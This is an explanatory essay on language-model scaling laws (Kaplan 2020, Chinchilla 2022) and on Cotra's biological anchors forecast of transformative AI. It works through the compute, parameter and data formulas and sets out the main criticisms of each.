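L is the predicted loss per token, N the number of parameters and U the number of unique tokens. (In the paper, D is the dataset size, so U, U_c and α_U appear as D, D_c and α_D.) N_c and U_c are scale constants that depend on how the text is divided into tokens. The exponents α_N and α_U determine how fast the loss falls with model size and data. The fitted values are N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³, U_c = 1.8 × 10¹³, α_N = 0.076 and α_U = 0.103. They differ slightly from those in the table because this fit used all the runs at once.

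With unlimited data, the second term vanishes, leaving a power law in parameters, and with a model of unlimited size, only the data term remains. Otherwise, the larger term affects the loss more. A model with 100 million parameters and 2.2 billion tokens of text has a predicted loss of 2.86. Ten times as much text would lower it to 2.77, ten times as many parameters to 2.62, and both together to 2.37. *Skaling* (2026) combines this way of coupling parameters and data with the exponents of a 2022 law. In most of its tests, the combination predicts losses more accurately than the 2022 law.

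The joint formula also gives a rule for avoiding overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training text that don't carry over to new text. Runs that differed only in their random starting values had losses about 0.02 apart, so Kaplan and colleagues ignored any penalty from limited data below that level. To stay below it, a developer needs

U ≳ 5,000 × N^0.74

The unique text a model needs grows with its size raised to the power α_N/α_U, so a model eight times as large needs about five times as much. Under this rule, a model with a billion parameters needs 23 billion tokens, about the size of WebText2. Kaplan and colleagues had not tuned their safeguards against overfitting for each size of model and dataset, so a developer who did might need less text.

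### Dividing a compute budget

The overfitting rule doesn't say how to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of compute. For that, Kaplan and colleagues described how the loss falls during training when data is plentiful:

L(N, S) = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (S_c / S)^0.76

S is the number of parameter updates, adjusted for batch size, and S_c is about 2,100. The first term is the loss that would remain after endless training, and the second is the extra loss from stopping early. With a fixed compute budget and batch size, a model with one percent more parameters gets one percent fewer updates, which lowers the first term by about 0.077 percent and raises the second by about 0.76 percent. These changes cancel when the second term is about a tenth of the first, so the developer should stop training when the loss is about 10 percent above the level it would reach with endless training.

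Stopping training this early was a large departure from usual practice, which Kaplan and colleagues took to be training until the loss was within 2 percent of its final level. By stopping at 10 percent instead, a developer could reach the same loss with a model 2.7 times as large, 7.7 times fewer updates and 65 percent less compute.

To see how the best choice changes as budgets grow, they wrote compute as C = 6NBS, where B is the batch size in tokens. B times S is the number of training tokens, D. The exponents come from three steps:

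- In the experiments, the best model size grew as C^0.73. The learning-curve formula predicts almost the same exponent, 0.71.
- Up to a critical batch size, a developer can use larger batches and fewer updates at little cost in compute. This size grows as the loss falls, roughly as L^−4.8. Since the loss falls as C^−0.05, the batch size grows as C^0.24.
- The exponents for N, B and S have to add up to one, which leaves 0.03 for the number of updates.

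Training tokens therefore grow as C^(0.24 + 0.03), or C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the best model has 10^0.73 or about 5.4 times as many parameters, but processes only 10^0.27 or about 1.9 times as many tokens. (The 2022 paper *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* gives these factors as 5.5 and 1.8.) Tokens per parameter fall to about a third. Over a billionfold increase in compute, parameters would grow 3.7 million-fold and tokens only about 270-fold.

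However, a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the optimal size needs at most 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss. A model at the small end of that range processes twice the optimal number of tokens, and one at the large end processes about half. So even if the law were exactly right, two developers could both train efficiently while one used nearly four times as much data as the other.

Later that year, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, found similar exponents for images, video, combinations of text and images, and mathematics problems. The best model size N grew with compute C as C^0.64 to C^0.75, depending on the domain. They concluded that training data should grow only as about N^0.4 if training uses each example once. This made the rule look close to universal, but the two papers shared several researchers and much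 of their method, so both could contain the same mistake. Kaplan and colleagues had also noted some evidence against the rule, a 2017 study by Joel Hestness and others which found that datasets should grow faster than models.

### Two rules for data that collide

The exponents 0.74 and 0.27 are easy to confuse because both describe how data should grow. The exponent 0.74 relates unique data to model size when a developer trains a model close to convergence, while 0.27 relates training tokens to compute when the developer stops early to save compute. A model as large as GPT-3 would need about a trillion unique tokens to avoid overfitting near convergence, but compute-optimal training would process only about 120 billion.

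The rules also diverge as compute grows. If N grows as C^0.73, the overfitting rule requires unique data to grow as C^0.54, or 3.5-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. Compute-optimal training processes only 1.9 times as many tokens for the same increase, so even if it never repeats data, its unique data grows too slowly. Eventually the loss predicted from compute would be lower than the lowest loss possible with that amount of data.

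Kaplan and colleagues pointed out this contradiction themselves. They estimated that the predictions would conflict at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, with about a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, and warned that these figures could be off by a factor of ten either way. They conjectured that language models might have extracted all the reliable information in text by that point. They also thought that point was many orders of magnitude away, but training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days the same year.

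### The large models of 2020 and 2021

The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, credits the scaling laws for OpenAI's decision to train much larger models on many fewer tokens than was usual. Other developers soon built models at least as large. The table also lists AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1, DeepMind's Gopher, and Megatron-Turing NLG, built jointly by Microsoft and NVIDIA. The figures for Jurassic-1 come from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, those for Gopher from *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), and those for Megatron-Turing NLG from *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022).

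| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 (2021) | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (2021) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |

(The slightly higher token count for Gopher in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* is 325 billion.)

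By the 6ND rule, Megatron-Turing NLG used about 9,900 petaflop/s-days of compute, 2.7 times as much as GPT-3 and very close to the level at which Kaplan and colleagues expected their predictions to contradict each other. Under their law, the model should have been trained on about 30 percent more tokens than GPT-3. It was trained on 10 percent fewer, so the whole increase in compute came from model size.

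A shortage of text doesn't explain this. DeepMind had collected 2.35 trillion tokens for Gopher and used less than 13 percent of them. Smith and colleagues had only 339 billion tokens, but they had filtered them from larger sources and aimed for about that many.

It is less clear how closely developers followed the law. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) converts it into a formula for the best model size for any amount of compute. For GPT-3's compute, the formula gives about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Kaplan and colleagues' own constants, which assume training at the critical batch size, give about 310 billion parameters. By either calculation, GPT-3 was too small and trained on too much text to match the law, though OpenAI had moved in its direction.

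Some developers may have copied GPT-3's token count. DeepMind trained all six models in the Gopher family on 300 billion tokens, as OpenAI had done with the GPT-3 series. A fixed token count makes it easy to compare models of different sizes. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* attributes the common figure of about 300 billion tokens to both the scaling laws and GPT-3's example. Gundlach and colleagues caution that which recipe the developers used is unclear for many models.

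The GPT-3 results also seemed to support the law, because the loss kept falling with compute nearly as predicted for another two orders of magnitude. But they did not test how best to divide compute between model size and data, because OpenAI did not train a smaller model on more text with the same compute as the largest one.

### What the law implied for compute forecasts

A forecaster who accepted the 2020 law would expect growth in compute to go mainly into larger models. If compute doubled every 9.9 months, the rate Sevilla and colleagues later estimated for large-scale systems, the best model size would double about every 14 months and the number of training tokens only about every three years. After a 300,000-fold increase in compute, like the one OpenAI charted from 2012 to 2017, the best model would have about 10,000 times as many parameters but train on only about 30 times as many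 tokens.

This made it seem safe to leave data out of a forecast. Because the exponent for data is so small, ten times as much text would be enough for about 5,000 times as much compute. Developers would probably run out of money or chips before they ran out of text. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "Big models may be more important than big data." Under the overfitting rule, however, ten times as much text would be enough for only about 70 times as much compute. A forecast that used only the compute-optimal exponent would miss that constraint.

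In 2022, DeepMind researchers revised the 2020 law, finding that parameters and training tokens should grow roughly equally as compute increases. For a hundredfold increase in compute, the 2020 law implied only 3.5 times as many training tokens, while the 2022 finding implies about 10 times as many. Later work traced the difference largely to the small models in the 2020 experiments. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* shows that leaving out embedding parameters distorts the result for such models.

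## Biological anchors: a compute forecast with a data requirement inside it

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a long draft report by Ajeya Cotra (2020), estimated when AI might transform the world economy. Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, drew on the scaling laws OpenAI had published months earlier. She asked how much compute it would take to train an AI system capable of this and when a developer could afford it. Her forecast is about compute, but it gives most weight to a formula that first calculates how much data the system needs.

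Transformative AI (TAI) is AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra took this to mean a tenfold rise in the economic growth rate, from about 3 percent a year to about 30. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) explains, she narrowed the question to a single trained model, many copies of which would together have that effect.

### From a compute requirement to a date

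The forecast compares what training would require with what developers could afford:

- Cotra estimated the compute needed to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. Because this is very uncertain, the estimate is a probability distribution that covers many orders of magnitude.
- She lowered the requirement for later years, assuming that better algorithms would halve it every two to three years, up to a limit.
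- She projected how much compute a dollar would buy, starting from 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and doubling every 2.5 years until it levelled off at about a million times that.
- She projected the most that anyone would spend on one training run. This reached $1 billion in 2025 and then doubled every two years, with a ceiling of one percent of the largest economy's output.
- For each year, she multiplied spending by FLOP per dollar. The share of the distribution below the result is the probability that someone could afford to train a transformative model.

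For example, spending would reach about $180 billion by 2040, and a dollar would buy about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so one run could use 4.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If better algorithms halved the requirement every 2.5 years, that run would achieve as much as one using 1.2 × 10³³ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This example ignores the gradual slowing that Cotra built into the trends. The probability for 2040 is the chance that the requirement with 2020 algorithms is below 1.2 × 10³³ FLOP.

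According to Epoch AI, Cotra's best guesses put the probability at about 8 percent by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. It passed 50 percent in 2052, which she rounded to 2050 for her median date for transformative AI itself.

The forecast has separate projections for algorithms, hardware prices and spending, but none for the supply of data. Data can affect the forecast date only by changing the compute requirement.

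### The six anchors

Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra could not directly measure how much compute it would take. She took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and looked for biological quantities that might indicate how much compute it takes to produce. She called these quantities anchors, and weighted each one by her probability that it best describes the minimum compute needed.

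| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model that learns from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized model that learns from hours or days at a time | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
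| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized model that learns from months or years at a time | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

(Epoch AI's explainer swaps the weights, giving the short horizon 15 percent and the long horizon 20 percent.) Cotra reserved the remaining 10 percent for the possibility that training would take more compute than any anchor suggests. She assumed that in that case transformative AI would not arrive this century.

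She also adjusted the distributions for what had already happened. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft, had used about 10²³ FLOP and was not transformative, so she ruled out requirements below that. She reduced the probability of anything up to 10²⁷ FLOP, reasoning that a company would already have paid for such a run if it expected enormous profits. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10 percent of the short-horizon one.

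### The formula for the neural-network anchors

The three neural-network anchors carry 65 percent of the weight. For these, Cotra calculated training compute as

C = F × H × K × N^0.8

F is the compute the model uses per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. A language model processes about three or four words of text in a subjective second. H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds. The rest of the formula, K × N^0.8, is the number of samples the model needs, where N is the number of parameters (P in the report) and K is a constant.

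The effective horizon length is roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. Feedback on next-word prediction comes almost at once, so the horizon is about a second. If a model is learning to run a research project, the feedback might not come until the project ends. One horizon's worth of experience counts as one sample, however long it lasts. Cotra assumed that doubling the horizon doubles the total experience needed.

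Her central estimate for F was 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times her estimate for the brain. She based the parameter count, N, on existing networks, which perform about 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run. If a transformative model ran 0.1 to 10 times a second, it would use 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She chose a value of about 30. Dividing F by this gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 has and slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

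The exponent of 0.8 is a compromise. Learning theory suggests that data should grow in proportion to parameters, while some experiments, including those behind the Kaplan laws, suggest slower growth. Cotra treated the exponent as uncertain, with 0.8 as the median. In one of her calculations, K is 1,700.

The short-horizon anchor covers horizons from 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds, with a median of about 32. With these central values, the calculation is:

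- Samples: 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁴
- Experience: 6.5 × 10¹⁴ × 32 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁶ subjective seconds
- Compute: 2 × 10¹⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 2 × 10³² FLOP

This is about 20 times the report's median of 10³¹. Cotra multiplied probability distributions, and the median of the result need not equal the product of the central values. A comment on her 2022 follow-up post gives the report's median requirement as 22 trillion samples. At 32 seconds each, those samples would take 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is close to her median.

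Making the horizon longer doesn't change the number of samples, but it makes each of them longer, so the total experience and the compute rise together:

| Median horizon | Samples | Total experience (subjective years) | Compute from central values (FLOP) | Report's median (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 seconds | 650 trillion | 660 million | 2 × 10³² | 10³¹ |
| 8.8 hours | 650 trillion | 650 billion | 2 × 10³⁵ | 3 × 10³⁴ |
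| 1 year | 650 trillion | 650 trillion | 2 × 10³⁸ | 10³⁸ |

A larger model also requires more data and compute. If F grows in proportion to N, a model ten times as large needs 6.3 times as many samples and 63 times as much compute. For a fixed horizon, data therefore grows as C^0.44, so a hundredfold increase in compute requires 7.7 times as much data. That is closer to the tenfold increase implied by the 2022 finding than to the 3.5-fold increase under the Kaplan laws.

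The genome anchor uses the same formula with only 750 million parameters and a horizon of 1 to 32 years. Its model uses as much compute per subjective second as the others. Its median is about 30,000 times lower than the long-horizon one because a model with so few parameters needs far fewer samples.

The formula, like the D in 6ND, counts the experience a model processes. Cotra expected training to use each example about once and let the uncertainty in K cover any repetition. Her data requirement is therefore roughly a requirement for unique data, unless developers can repeat examples without much loss.

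### How long the horizon might be

Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. The case for a long horizon starts from how slowly machines learn. AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft, while professional players need a few years. GPT-3 processed about 3,000 years' worth of reading but was still much less useful than a person in almost any job involving language. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as people do, and doubted that researchers could write an algorithm that did so directly.

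The alternative is meta-learning, in which training produces a model that is good at learning. To tell which of two models learns a complicated skill better, one might have to watch both learn it, which could take months. Evolution involved a similar delay, because it selected animals for their ability to learn and each generation lasted months or years.

Cotra also gave several reasons why the horizon might be much shorter. People can reward a step that looks promising without waiting for its final result, as adults do when they praise a child for doing homework. A model might learn short steps of reasoning and then chain them together. Skills learned on short problems might carry over to long ones. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, trained with a horizon of about two minutes, beat strong players in games of about 20 minutes because its excellent fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

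Real training would mix horizons, and even a little long-horizon data can dominate the average. If one percent of the samples last a year and the rest last a second, the average is more than three and a half days. Cotra also considered a mixture in which a fraction q of the data has the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder has a horizon ten times as long, and so on up to a billion seconds. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. Nobody knew what q would be for a transformative task, and the compute requirement differs about 150,000-fold between these two values of q.

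Later experiments partly supported the formula. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* (2023) studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. Training compute still followed a power law in model size, with an exponent similar to that for language models, but the multiplier in front of it varied a lot between environments. This matches the general pattern Cotra assumed but doesn't give the multiplier for a task such as scientific research. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* concludes that horizon length is hard to use for quantitative predictions of compute, though it may give qualitative insight. One test it proposes is to train models on the same concrete task with reward functions that have different horizons.

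### The experience behind the lifetime and evolution anchors

The lifetime anchor doesn't use the formula. Cotra assumed that an intelligent person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity, and that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s:

10⁹ seconds × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s = 10²⁴ FLOP

The billion seconds are the data in this calculation, measured by how long the experience lasts. Cotra then raised the estimate about a thousandfold, partly because current models need more experience than people do. By her count, GPT-3 had read about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar had played for 10,000 lifetimes. (Ruling out small training runs moved the median from 10²⁷ to the 10²⁸ FLOP in the table.)

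A developer could use the thousandfold increase for a larger model, more experience or both. With 10²⁷ FLOP, a model that used 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second could train for 100 lifetimes, while a model that used 10¹² could train for a million. The lifetime anchor therefore doesn't determine how much data the developer would need.

Seconds are also a poor unit for comparing a child with a language model. In the comments on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), one reader estimated that a person takes in a million bits a second through the senses, or 10¹⁵ bits by age 32. Another guessed that each of GPT-3's tokens contains at most 20 bits, or 6 × 10¹² bits over its whole training run. By this measure a person has had over 160 times as much data as GPT-3, and by Cotra's measure a hundredth as much. Much of what the eyes take in is repetitive, so neither ratio is enough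 to show how efficiently people learn.

The lifetime calculation also counts only computation inside the brain. A child learns from parents, teachers, other children and a physical world that responds to the child's actions, and none of these add to the 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the figure as a forecast means assuming that a developer could obtain equally useful experience at little extra cost. Cotra did consider that evolution may have given children built-in expectations about faces, objects and language, and she thought that supplying these to a machine might take more compute.

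The evolution anchor includes the process that produced those expectations. Cotra estimated that nervous systems had existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds, that about 10²¹ of our ancestors or creatures like them were alive at any time, and that each had about as much computing power as a nematode, a tiny worm:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

This implies 10³⁷ animal-seconds of experience, in an environment the size of a planet that supplied food, predators, rivals and mates. The 10⁴¹ FLOP don't include the compute needed to simulate any of that environment. In discussing long training horizons, Cotra said she expected an environment to take much less compute to run than the model learning in it. That is plausible for a brain-sized model in a simple virtual world. But even a crude simulation of the soil around a worm could easily take more compute than the worm's nervous system,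 which performs 10,000 FLOP/s.

A developer would not have to copy nature exactly. Cotra pointed out that evolution used far larger populations than it needed and selected animals by a very noisy measure, since survival depends partly on luck. Artificial environments could test the desired abilities with less noise. But the developer would still have to design environments rich enough to reward general intelligence, and the anchor includes no estimate of how hard that would be.

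### Data needed and data available

The report models the amount of data a transformative model would need but mostly assumes that developers could get it. Cotra gave a 90 percent probability that training would work with the evolution anchor's compute or less, but only "given access to the requisite data and environments". She expected the cost of acquiring data to be small compared with the cost of compute. She didn't expect data, environments or human feedback to be the main obstacle, though she acknowledged that they might cause delays.

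One of Cotra's own examples shows how much data she assumed would be available. She estimated what it would take to train a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. The model would have at least 3 billion parameters, use 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and have a horizon of one hour. The formula gives about 65 billion samples and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which she priced at $200 million. (The printed calculation has 10¹¹ in place of the number of parameters, but its result fits 3 billion.) She suggested that models were still poor at this kind of learning because nobody had paid for enough compute, "assuming that training data is not a bottleneck".

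The 65 billion samples are hour-long attempts to learn a game, more than 7 million years of play in total. Computers can run games quickly and cheaply, but the model is supposed to practise learning unfamiliar games, so it would need many different ones. If developers had only a few thousand games, most attempts would repeat a game the model already knew, and buying more compute wouldn't solve that problem by itself.

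Cotra suggested different sources of data for different horizons. For short horizons, she described models that learn from internet text, code or recordings of customer-service calls, and then from people's ratings. For long horizons, she imagined many copies of a model competing and cooperating in rich simulated worlds for several subjective years at a time. The copies would generate their own data, much as AlphaGo Zero did by playing itself, but without Go's fixed rules and clear winner.

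The long-horizon anchor practically requires simulation. Its 650 trillion subjective years are about 200 times the combined first 32 years of life of everyone who has ever lived (about 100 billion people, according to Epoch AI). Cotra noted that the model would have to run much faster than real time and could interact with people for only a tiny part of its training. To make do with less human feedback, developers could train a small model to predict people's ratings and then use its predictions to train the large one.

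For short horizons, the supply of text gives a rough check. A commenter on Cotra's 2022 post compared the report's 22 trillion samples with the blogger Nostalgebraist's estimate that about 3.2 trillion tokens of public text were available for training. The shortage is larger than the sevenfold gap between those figures, because each sample contains more than one token. GPT-3's 3,000 years of reading imply about three tokens per subjective second, so a 32-second sample contains about 100 tokens. The requirement is then about 2 quadrillion tokens, some 660 times the estimated supply. Even with a one-second horizon, 22 trillion samples would contain 66 trillion tokens, 20 times the supply.

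The commenter noted that the estimate left out private messages and transcripts of recordings, and that a model could learn from video, audio and human feedback. Developers short of data could also use more compute and less text, though this would be less efficient. Another commenter expected researchers to find ways of learning from less data, and thought the shortage would seem less important by 2025. These are reasonable grounds for thinking the data requirement could be met or reduced, but the 2020 forecast doesn't assign a probability or a date to any of these developments, although it does for cheaper chips and larger budgets.

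### Objections to the anchors

The best-known criticism of the report questioned whether biology can be used to estimate how much compute AI needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) opens with an imagined conversation in which Hans Moravec predicts human-level AI for around 2010 (his forty-year estimate was for personal computers). Yudkowsky argued that such forecasts never work because brains and computers use resources so differently. In his view, the compute required depends on what researchers know about building AI, and they won't know the relevant facts until they are close to succeeding. He also thought the forecast was too late, because he expected new methods to arrive before anyone could afford the brute-force route. His main objection was a separate one, that the estimate was very weak evidence about the date in either direction.

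If he was right about new methods, they could also make the data requirement obsolete. The exponent of 0.8 and the constant K describe how neural networks learned in 2020, and a method that learned from much less experience would change both. Cotra's allowance for algorithmic progress lowers the compute requirement each year, but it does not separate the effects of smaller models, less data and more efficient arithmetic.

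Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he interpreted the report as estimating when developers could train transformative AI by brute force if nobody found a better way. He objected in a reply to Yudkowsky that the essay made the report seem to assume that transformative AI would arrive through the machine learning methods of the time.

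This answers the charge that the report ignored new methods, but it makes the missing data projection more important. If the date is a rough upper bound, a developer must be able to carry out the brute-force plan once the compute is affordable. Without enough suitable training data, the plan would fail and the date would have to be later. Yudkowsky's main reason for doubting the bound implies that AI will come sooner, whereas a data shortage would delay it.

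David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, mainly criticized how it combined the anchors, according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*. Cotra treated the anchors as rival answers and took a weighted average of their distributions, which leaves a very wide range. If they were instead separate measurements of the same quantity, the usual statistical method would give more weight to the more precise ones and produce a narrower range.

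The anchors' data requirements are some reason to think of the anchors as rivals. In one, a model learns from an amount of experience measured in human lifetimes, and in another it needs hundreds of trillions of years of experience. An average of the two would not describe any training run that someone might attempt. The combined forecast therefore has a meaningful probability for each amount of compute, but no single data requirement.

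### The 2022 revision and later verdicts

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15 to 35 percent. One of the main reasons was that she had previously imagined a model that could do nearly all remote work, especially scientific research, but now thought automating most of AI research would be enough. AI researchers working at many times the usual speed, she reasoned, would soon build systems that could do the rest.

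This also changed how much experience she thought a model would need. A model that writes code for AI experiments might not have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, so she put more weight on short horizons. She added an anchor for simply scaling up language models, with a horizon of about one second instead of 32. For a model of the same size, that cuts both the experience and the compute 32-fold. She had decided that the first transformative models might not need the kind of meta-learning she had described, though she had not seen much evidence that it would take less compute than she had thought.

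The supply of data mattered here too, because there was unusually plentiful data for coding, the task Cotra now considered decisive. She noted that developers could train a coding model on public code, companies' private code, recordings of programmers' keystrokes and exercises generated by smaller models. She also thought that most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in its code, while a paper on a biology experiment leaves out much of the thought and work behind it. The 2022 finding that parameters and data should grow together pushed her forecast slightly later, because it meant that her fixed-size model needed more data than she had assumed.

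Other changes concerned compute and research. In 2020, a dollar bought nearly ten times as much compute as Cotra had estimated. Deep learning had also continued to improve with scale, and models had scored higher than forecasters expected on several tests.

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* runs Cotra's model with figures from a forecasting tournament on existential risks. With the forecasters' median inputs for hardware, spending and algorithms, the model gives a probability of about 20 percent for transformative AI by 2050, compared with Cotra's 46 percent. The most aggressive inputs give 32 percent and the most conservative give 7 percent.

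By 2026, even Cotra's original figure seemed much too low to many observers. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander looked for the error using John Crox's comparison of her forecasts with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra had been close on spending and hardware prices, but she had left out the growing length of training runs. She had also expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, and they became about three times as efficient each year. Effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

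Cotra based the low figure mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for a transformative model, since researchers could not work directly on a task nobody had yet achieved. Astral Codex Ten argues that matching AlexNet had become easy, with little left to gain, while the most advanced systems still had plenty of room to improve. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

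Effective horizon length measures how much experience it takes to learn whether a change to the model is an improvement. Alexander also judges the horizons by a different quantity, the length of tasks that AI can complete. By the time he wrote, AI systems had mastered tasks that take people seconds and were working through those that take hours, so he concludes that the seconds-long horizon was too short for human-level AI. Cotra, however, had listed several ways a model trained mostly over short horizons could come to handle long tasks.

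Alexander does not mention data when he explains the error. The comparison he used covers spending, prices, the length of training runs and algorithms, so it can't show whether developers found as much data as the anchors required. It also doesn't separate better algorithms from better training data, although both can reduce the compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance.

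## 2022: the finding that parameters and data should grow together

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (March 2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, which overturned the 2020 rule. Researchers usually call this the Chinchilla result, after the model DeepMind trained to test it.

### Three estimates of the best split

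DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most of them had over 500 million parameters, while many of the models that Kaplan and colleagues trained had fewer than 100 million. The researchers estimated the best model size for a given amount of compute in three ways:

- They trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths of time, the longest 16 times the shortest. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they looked up which model had reached the lowest loss.
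- They chose nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and spent each one on models of many sizes. At every budget, the loss was high for the smallest models, which had too few parameters, and for the largest, which saw too little text. The researchers fitted a parabola to the losses to find the best size in between.
- They fitted a formula for the loss to the final results of all these runs, and calculated the best split from the formula.

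| Method | Parameters grow as | Training tokens grow as | Increase in tokens for 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss at each level of compute | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | 10-fold |
| Fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | 10.5-fold |
| Formula for the loss | C^0.46 | C^0.54 | 12-fold |
| Kaplan and colleagues (2020) | C^0.73 | C^0.27 | 3.5-fold |

DeepMind repeated the second method on two other datasets. Training tokens grew as C^0.50 for a filtered crawl of the web and as C^0.47 for computer code.

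### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind had trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, using 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. The three methods implied that the best model for that much compute would have only 40 to 70 billion parameters. DeepMind chose the top of this range and trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

DeepMind already had enough text to train Chinchilla, since it had used only a small part of what it collected for Gopher. It still trained on the largest source, a collection of web pages, 1.24 times and on Wikipedia 3.4 times, but used only part of the books, news and code. If training used all of a source before repeating any of it, about 1.27 trillion of the 1.4 trillion tokens were unique.

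Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every test:

| Test | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam-style questions in 57 subjects) | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| RACE-h (high-school reading comprehension) | 82.3% | 71.6% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions, 64 worked examples given) | 35.5% | 28.2% |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 77.4% | 74.5% |
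| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 80.8% | 79.2% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

Chinchilla's MMLU score also exceeded the 63.4 percent that competitive forecasters had expected the best model to reach by June 2023. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on four of the 57 MMLU subjects and four of the 62 BIG-bench tasks. It also took less compute to run than Gopher because it had a quarter of the parameters.

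The comparison is an imperfect test of the split between parameters and data. DeepMind also changed the method for updating parameters, which it said improved the loss, and made smaller changes to the tokenizer and the mix of text. A model trained on four times as much text is also more likely to have seen the test material, so DeepMind gave less weight to tests of plain text prediction than to MMLU and BIG-bench.

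DeepMind compared the two rules more directly in a smaller experiment. For 10²¹ FLOP, the best model size was about 4.7 billion parameters under Kaplan and colleagues' law and about 2.9 billion under DeepMind's. DeepMind trained one model of roughly each size with the same batch size, learning rate and proportions, and the smaller one reached a lower loss. But DeepMind made no such comparison at scales between this experiment and the two large models, which used over 500 times as much compute, so there was little evidence that the rule held across that range.

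### Deriving the split from the formula

DeepMind's third method uses this formula for the loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable, and even a perfect model can't predict with certainty which day of the week will follow "see you on". The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from training runs.

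With a fixed amount of compute, C = 6ND, so D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula leaves N as the only unknown:

L = E + A × N^(−α) + B × (6N/C)^β

The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero. Multiplying that derivative by N and rearranging gives

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

This equation describes a balance. If a developer makes the model one percent larger and trains it on one percent less text, the parameter term falls by α percent and the data term rises by β percent. At the best split, these two changes cancel. Solving for N and D gives

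N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

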